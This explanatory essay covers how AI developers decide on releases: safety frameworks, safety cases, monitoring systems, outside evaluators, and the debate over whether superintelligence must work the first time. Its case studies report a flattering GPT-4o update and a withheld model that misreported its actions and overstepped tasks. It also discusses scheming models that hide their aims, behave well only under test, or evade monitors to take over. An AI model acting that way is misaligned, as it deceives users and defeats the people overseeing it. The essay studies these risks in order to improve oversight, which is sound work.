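| Main evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | Safety case for each capability level reached |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group | Senior executives, with the board and trust able to block major advances | A corporate governance body |
| What should stop a release | Safeguards that don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A risk that those in charge judge too high | A safety case that the body finds inadequate |

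All three leave the most important judgment to people inside the company, because none of the phrases in the last row has a numerical definition. They also make some allowance for what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's promise to halt a potentially dangerous model no longer applies if a competitor has already released a similar one. Such promises had been common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share.

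A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that one company's delay may prevent little harm if a similar model is already on sale. But each company can make this argument about the others, and several such models may pose a greater risk than one.

Developers can also change the thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, changed the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Definitions written in 2023 may well fit 2026 models poorly, but a threshold gives much less protection if the developer can move it after seeing the test results, just as a test plan does if the team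 extends it after a failure.

OpenAI now wants a yardstick that all developers would share. In an essay of 30 November, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would base these largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to each word that actually came next, its perplexity is

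exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is harder to dispute than a panel's opinion about danger, and developers can track it throughout training. But it measures general ability, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking skill or in how honestly they report their actions. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

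### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for the smaller claims, and an argument for why all of this is enough.

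The hospital might claim that its booking agent is safe enough to handle cancellations at one clinic for three months. It could support this with three smaller claims. The first is that the model rarely asks to cancel an appointment the patient wants, based on 3,000 messages from the clinic's own patients. The second is that the permission service never opens another patient's record, which an engineer has proved. The third is that staff can restore any wrongly cancelled appointment within a day, which they have practiced. The hospital could then argue that a patient loses a wanted appointment only if the model or the identity service makes an error, the permission check lets it through, and nobody restores the appointment.

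A defeater is a fact that would destroy the support for a claim if it were true. It can attack the case in different places:

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The evidence is false | The test log left out messages that crashed the agent |
| The evidence is true but doesn't support the claim | All 3,000 messages were in English, and a third of the clinic's patients write in other languages |
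| The argument leaves out a route to the accident | The calendar connector can cancel the wrong slot after every check has passed |
| The claim itself is false | A patient lost a scan during the trial |

Only the last of these proves the agent is unsafe. The others leave the hospital without good reason to believe it is safe, which should be enough to delay the release.

A published example for AI models is the *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model can't significantly help attackers because it lacks the skill. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of defeaters for such arguments. Its questions include whether skilled attackers might combine the model with tools the testers didn't have, whether the assumptions of separate safety cases contradict each other, and whether the developer has looked for evidence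 against its own claim. A checklist can't include defeaters nobody has thought of, but developers who use this one are at least prompted to look for them by the last question.

### How doubt accumulates

A safety case that needs all of its claims to be true works like a series system. Suppose it has ten claims and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't, the chance can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, by the same limits that apply to dependent parts.

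| Necessary claims | Confidence in each | All true, if independent | All true, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

A case with ten necessary claims needs about 99.5% confidence in each claim to support its conclusion with 95% confidence. Reviewers who check the claims one at a time may find each convincing and approve a case that is barely more likely than not to be sound.

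The 40% is the chance that the developer is relying on a faulty argument, not the chance that the system will cause harm. If a claim is false, the argument fails, but the system may still be safe for other reasons. Still, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is faulty, as in Strigini's example of a safety analysis that might be wrong.

Claims can also reinforce each other if each gives a separate reason to believe the same thing. Anthropic's August Risk Report makes eight main claims about the danger that a model might work against its developer. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, models it deliberately trained badly, the actual training process and an assessment of the finished model. None of the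 four is stronger than "unlikely".

Four moderate reasons to think a model is sound can add up to a strong one. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each of four findings is twice as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent given whether the model is misaligned, they reduce the odds to 1 to 64, and the suspicion falls to about 1.5%. But if the checks that produced them would all miss the same kind of misalignment, the four findings may be worth no more than one, which leaves the suspicion at about 11%.

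A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests, which could weaken several of the findings at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and accepts that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The overlap between findings therefore matters at least as much as the strength of each one.

### Whether to use numbers

Anthropic argued in an earlier set of safety case sketches that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably impossible, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit is hard to find when risk is described in words instead of numbers. After the incidents of the summer, SC Media reports, Anthropic raised one category of risk from "very low" to "low", but a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. It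 is also hard to see how doubts accumulate when they are described in words, because "unlikely" can't be multiplied by "somewhat unlikely".

The objection is that developers would mostly be inventing the numbers, which is similar to Leveson's objection to probabilities for software design mistakes. A developer has no record of a thousand similar models showing how many were secretly misaligned. If approval required an estimate of 95%, the people who want to release the model would also have a reason to arrive at that number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the field has no established method for making safety cases and no agreed standard for them to meet, and advises against relying on them until the methods are more robust.

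Reviewers' probability estimates seem more useful for checking the argument than for announcing a final probability. If reviewers privately write down their confidence in each claim before they meet, a claim that gets 60% from one and 99% from another needs more discussion. Some claims can be checked within weeks, such as a claim that monitors will catch 95% of planted errors. By recording reviewers' confidence in these claims, a developer could learn whether they are right about as often as they expect to be. Even reviewers with a good record may be unable to judge the chance of a catastrophe, but a bad record would be a strong warning against relying on their estimates.

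### OpenAI's rule for research jobs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

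The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Under the guidelines, developers should check the training tasks for ways to cheat, penalize models that cheat, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide bad intentions from the graders. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and install monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

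The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a case, and people who disagree set out in advance how the run might go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that the board and ordinary technical staff should be able to block a run too. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because attempts are more common than successes, so they provide more evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

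By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a system called Control Room can stop such jobs. The servers that run the model use each job's identification number to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor triggers a stop, the servers cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse all requests.

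This is much better than trusting each research team to build its own off switch. But the 35 seconds begin when the monitor decides to act, so an agent can still work for hours if the monitor is slow. The approval rule also guarantees only that a document exists. If fully rigorous safety cases are still an aspiration, OpenAI must be approving jobs on weaker ones, and outsiders can't easily judge how much weaker.

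### The objections of safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out the most useful parts of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. Much of the AI literature instead treats a safety case as a justification written after the model is finished, based on tests that found nothing wrong.

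They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made design choices to reduce the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe. A developer could likewise change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, or reconsider a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

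Feakins and colleagues also criticize how some of the arguments are built. In the 2024 template, a claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision people have already made. They see a similar worry in the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

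Their strongest point is that the long record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, which AI researchers cite as a reason to use them, is evidence only for the whole method. If developers leave out the early hazard analysis and the continuing updates, that record gives little reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

The comparison with engines has limits, though. Engineers understand fairly well how a change to a blade affects its strength, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's honesty, so they have to depend more on testing the result. Feakins and colleagues would probably answer that the safety case should list this ignorance as a hazard. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address their criticism by starting with the training tasks and graders, and the November post extends safety reviews through deployment.

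A demanding safety case may also take too long to complete. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) considers the objection that developers might not reach enough confidence in a reasonable time, and would then either delay their models or ignore the commitment. It suggests introducing the requirement gradually, since no AI company had published a comprehensive safety case when the paper appeared. A gradual introduction avoids commitments that developers can't meet, but in the meantime it lets them release models based on arguments they know to be incomplete.

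### Four decisions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in May that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval.

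The trial with users was almost certain to miss the fault because people tend to like flattery, and adding more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The capability thresholds could not have stopped the update either. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had limited its framework to risks that are severe, measurable, new, plausible, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and flattery doesn't fit that description well. The testers had the best evidence, but it wasn't quantified, while the favorable results were.

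**Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026.** Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in Anthropic's powerful Mythos class. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, the US government forced Anthropic to take the model offline after launch, even though Anthropic had worked with the government to find security flaws in the model and officials had raised no objection when the company announced the release. Anthropic made the model available again in July.

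It is unclear what, if anything, the earlier checks missed. If officials had learned of a new danger, then joint testing had failed to find it. But The Decoder names Anthropic's bad relations with the Pentagon as a likely factor, since the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Whatever the reason, Anthropic had treated the lack of an objection as permission, and the government could still object after the release.

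Soon afterwards, in summer 2026, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and officials approved access one customer at a time. An executive order had described such reviews as voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and that this process was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

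The government seems to have made its request out of general concern about what such models could do in cyberattacks, not because of a known fault in GPT-5.6. Outside groups had confirmed some of the risks that Anthropic described when it introduced the Mythos class in April. A limited preview like this reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it is a poor test of misuse. A canary release works because its users resemble later users, whereas government-approved companies are unlikely to misuse the model as criminals would.

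**GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026.** OpenAI held this model back because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two kinds of internal test. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi.

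Here the tests revealed the problem before release, and OpenAI acted on the results. Two circumstances made this easier than it might be next time. The company could compare the model with a predecessor, so it only had to show that the new model was worse, without deciding how much dishonesty is acceptable. It also lost relatively little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and hoped to train further models from the same base.

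| Release | Evidence beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good test scores, approval from trial users, unease among expert testers | Missed the flattery, which testers had partly sensed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Joint search for security flaws, no official objection | Did not prevent a forced withdrawal |
| GPT-5.6 | General concern about cyberattacks | Limited access without a known fault |
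| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on honesty and staying within its task | Caught before release |

OpenAI seems to have improved between the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra, since it now measures behavior that it once left to testers' impressions. But the public mainly learns of failures that cause a scandal and of problems that a company catches before release and chooses to announce. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models passed testing with faults that the tests didn't cover.

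### What the law requires

European and Californian rules make developers assess and report risks, but a developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, they should give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it, and should generally get some independent evaluation. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after its release.

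Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might escape human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will review the EU reports on its most capable models at least every six months to see whether they need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to other products raises the risk. The requirement to revise sooner matters more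 than the scheduled review, because a model can gain new tools many times in six months.

A state can also sue a developer after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful, but a court can act only after an incident has happened and the evidence has been presented.

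### What outside evaluators can see

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

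Apollo's part reads like a small safety case. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests don't make the models try to.
- The models haven't tried to during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. But the claims are far from independent. If the last is false, the absence of detected attempts is much weaker evidence for the second and third. Apollo would benefit from testing the last claim first, for example by training a model to hide such reasoning and checking whether the monitors detect it.

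The terms are better than an ordinary consultancy's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi also points out that Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and that these agreements give less than that.

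Even an auditor with full access studies only particular models over a particular period. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. A careful report on one model could easily appear after its successor is in use. Assessors can reduce the delay by checking the methods OpenAI uses for every model, such as its monitors and training records, but each new model may still evade a monitor that worked on the last one.

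## When a system has to work the first time

If one of OpenAI's monitors misses something, the company can fix the monitor and try again with the next model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers will eventually lose this second chance. His reason is that if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, turns against people and wins, nobody will be able to repair it.

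### The comparison with space probes

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses two Mars missions to explain the problem. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct some faults after launch. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years working on Mars, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which engineers needed to send a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

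NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics well, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

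First attempts can succeed. Viking 1 and its twin both landed safely and worked for years. But NASA's engineers understood their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs, as Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also points out. Yudkowsky thinks people could work out how to build safe superintelligence if they had a century and unlimited retries.

### Five premises

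Yudkowsky set out his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument needs roughly five premises:

1. At some point AI will be able to kill everyone, or take control for good, if it tries.
2. People could not undo such a failure.
3. Developers can test their methods only on AI that lacks this ability, and having the ability changes what an AI can gain by misbehaving.
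4. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict from those tests how the more powerful system will behave.
5. Many things have to go right for the system to be safe, and current methods are far from achieving them.

If all five are true, the first attempt will probably fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should make it. A review in Lawfare objects that they leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book's evidence. The stories about Mars probes show that a problem of this kind can be very hard, but not how hard this one is.

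The third premise is that safe tests differ from real use partly because their safety changes the incentives. The book's online supplement, which readers quote in the comments on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of choosing a co-worker called Bob as dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. Similarly, someone who looks after ten dollars honestly may steal a billion.

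A difference in conditions doesn't always matter. One commenter in the same discussion points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky thinks the step from today's models to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, so he would expect at least one difference to be fatal.

The fullest defence of the fifth premise is Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that builds trading drones. Amber, an investor, asks the security expert Coral to help make the drones secure. The founder plans to think about security once he has a prototype. Coral puts the odds at a million to one against a secure product and says tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success.

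If the chance of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Making the odds five times better helps a reasonably sound project much more than a hopeless one:

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds improve fivefold |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |

A series system with many weak parts behaves similarly. If 100 independent parts each have a reliability of 0.9, the system works about once in 38,000 attempts, and making ten of the parts perfect improves this only to about once in 13,000. Coral also insists that a team can't add security at the end. Every part an attacker can reach, and every part connected to it, has to be robust.

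The million-to-one odds are invented for a careless fictional founder, and the essay doesn't derive odds for AI. One reader objected that most real software is insecure and the world still gets by, because banks can reimburse customers who lose money to fraud. Coral concedes a similar point, that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible if the software can't destroy anything important. The fifth premise is therefore frightening only if the second also holds.

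### How multiplying can mislead

If ten independent things have to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten do is 35%. Yudkowsky himself has warned against calculations like this. He uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error of making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which makes the overall chance 1.6%. *The multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed the first four stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win it.

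Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how his view of Trump would change after each success. By the chain rule, the probability of each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose success in the first of the ten conditions raises the chance of each of the others to 97%, and the nine are otherwise independent. The result is

0.9 × 0.97⁹ = 0.68

The overall chance has nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%, although no single condition has become more likely to hold. Each of the other nine still has a 90% chance on average, so its chance must fall to 27% if the first condition fails.

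People also avoid probabilities near 100% because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that the markets' price for Trump implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures might have seemed rash without a market to support them. If 20 stages each have a true chance of 99%, the overall chance is 82%, but a cautious forecaster who assigns 90% to each stage gets 12%.

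A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same goal. If a project has a 35% chance of success by one route and the same chance by a second, independent route, its overall chance is 58%.

Multiplication is still valid, because the chain rule is always true. The mistakes are in the numbers and the choice of stages. Yudkowsky accepted that Silver's low starting figure could have been reasonable. Trump's early victories might have been improbable, and his later ones likely once he had won those.

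Yudkowsky says in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he has never used this style of reasoning, so the fallacy doesn't directly refute his case. It does weaken the popular version, in which people count the things that must go right and conclude that success is hopeless. If developers learned to make one model reliably honest, they could use it to check other safeguards, so one success would make several others more likely. If the model only seemed honest, those checks would fail together.

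### Six steps to catastrophe

Low estimates of the danger are open to the same objection. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skill, at a feasible cost | 65% |
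| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, so he avoided the simplest form of the mistake. Soares, who reviewed the report, still thought that dividing the question this way had lowered the answer. He put the probability at 77% or more.

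To reach 77% with six premises, a forecaster has to average about 96% on each. A forecaster who won't go above 90% on any premise can't get past 53% overall, whatever the evidence. Soares may still be wrong, since some of the premises may deserve 40%. But the result depends heavily on those judgments, and doubling the two 40% figures would raise it from 5% to 21%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

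When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of a list of steps, the wording of the question can affect the result more than the evidence does. Suppose a forecaster rates each step in any such list about 60% likely. If the question lists six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe comes out at about 5%. If it instead lists six steps that must all happen to avoid one, the chance of catastrophe comes out at about 95%.

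*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the chance of each. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a combined chance of 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the combined chance is 18%. A forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the chance of catastrophe from one list and the chance of safety from the other. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

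### The case for learning from each release

Most developers who disagree with Yudkowsky disagree about how much they can learn from weaker AI. They release models in steps, an approach they call iterative deployment. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last and gets somewhat more responsibility, so developers can learn from its failures what to fix while the damage is still limited.

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving his own view, changes the story of Bob to match. In his version, a series of Bobs would do real jobs of growing importance, perhaps running a town, then a province and only later a country. To surprise everyone at the end, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work, and be content to wait for a later model to seize power. Because many copies from several companies would be in use, Barak expects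 people to catch some of them much earlier.

He accepts that AI could eventually cause human extinction if all the deployed systems turned malicious at once, and he doesn't think developers will succeed by default. But if they fail, he expects them to have "had many shots and missed them all".

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on *Irretrievability* that the chance of catastrophe depends a good deal on what people do with weaker models first. People can study alignment on these models, use them for safety research and strengthen the world's defences. Marks thinks Yudkowsky explains how such work might fail but doesn't address the best reasons to expect it to help.

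Yudkowsky doesn't claim that tests on weaker systems teach nothing. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. The two sides therefore disagree about how much such tests teach, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose each of seven generations of AI carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe, given that the world has survived the earlier ones.

| Risk in each generation | Chance of surviving all seven |
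|---|---|
| 10% every time | 48% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 81% |
| 1% at first, then twice as much each time | 18% |

In the last row, the combined risk of the first four generations is only 14%, so the steps would probably seem to work until late in the series. Gradual release reduces the danger only if the lessons lower the risk faster than new abilities raise it.

### Good behavior before the opportunity

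A scheming model hides unwanted aims until it can act on them. One commenter under Barak's post shows how such a model's behavior could change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a model's estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days, and the developer learns nothing from those days about what it will do on the 23rd.

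The developer could try to trick the model into acting early. If the developer makes the model overestimate its chance of success by five percentage points, the model acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The developer would probably contain the model and could then study it, but would have taken a terrible risk to get one observation.

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI, says he expects researchers to be able to study some scheming models in advance. But the ones they catch may be unusually clumsy, so methods that work on them may fail on models that hide better. There may also be little time to study scheming models if AI speeds up AI research.

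Fixing visible failures can make a system look more reliable than it is. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are scheming and tests expose 15 of them. Retraining those 15 makes ten honest and teaches five to hide their scheming. The tests now find no scheming models, but ten remain, half the original number. A researcher who worked with Barak on a study of scheming warns in the discussion that observed misbehavior could fall to zero in this way.

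Barak agrees that scheming is among the hardest problems to study. He still thinks it would show up in real use well before any model could take over, and he notes that the study found some scheming tendencies in existing models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who led the scenario *AI 2027*, expects progress to be continuous but too fast for that kind of early warning. He doesn't expect an AI to take over its developer's data center, get caught and give everyone a chance to learn. He says he would be more hopeful if that happened repeatedly before an attempt that could succeed.

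### What the 2026 incidents add

The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits Barak's prediction that serious failures will appear before catastrophic ones. People discovered the break-in, and OpenAI has since introduced its Control Room system and safety cases for research jobs. Without the break-in, it might have introduced them later or not at all.

The same incident also partly supports Yudkowsky, because several safeguards failed together and OpenAI didn't realize until a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible. That delay is tolerable when the damage can be repaired, but it would be far too long if the system could use the time to make itself impossible to shut down.

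The incidents are much weaker evidence about scheming. The testers had assigned the agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the break-ins are better evidence of bad containment than of a hidden plan. They also can't show how many models have unwanted aims but behave well, because a model that successfully hid its aims would not have caused an incident.

OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows iterative deployment working as it should. But tests revealed that model's faults, and Yudkowsky's argument is about faults that wouldn't show up in testing.

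Even a clear warning helps only if people can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nobody can analyze in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could reproduce the Saturn V's fuel-line failure in a vacuum chamber. AI developers can often find the faulty network setting that let an agent escape, but explaining why it tried to escape is much harder.

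### When each side would be right

Iterative deployment would be the better policy if models with dangerous aims revealed them early, through clumsiness or impatience, or because some copies acted before others were ready. Developers would also need enough time between generations to find the cause of each failure, and they would have to stop while they fixed it. Barak admits that they might instead "explain away" the failures, with very bad results.

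Yudkowsky and Soares would be right if models become good at hiding before they become able to take over, and can tell a real opportunity from a staged one. A long record of good behavior would then be almost no evidence of safety. They could also be right even if models don't scheme, if progress is so fast that the last harmless model is a poor guide to the first dangerous one.

Researchers can test part of this before lives depend on the answer. They could train increasingly capable models, give some of them hidden aims, and ask a separate team to identify which ones. If the team's success rate holds up as the models improve, developers have more reason to trust what they see at each release. If it falls, each clean record is weaker evidence than the last. Even a good result would leave some of the gap that worries Yudkowsky, because planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise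 in ordinary training, and no safe experiment can give a model a real chance to take over.
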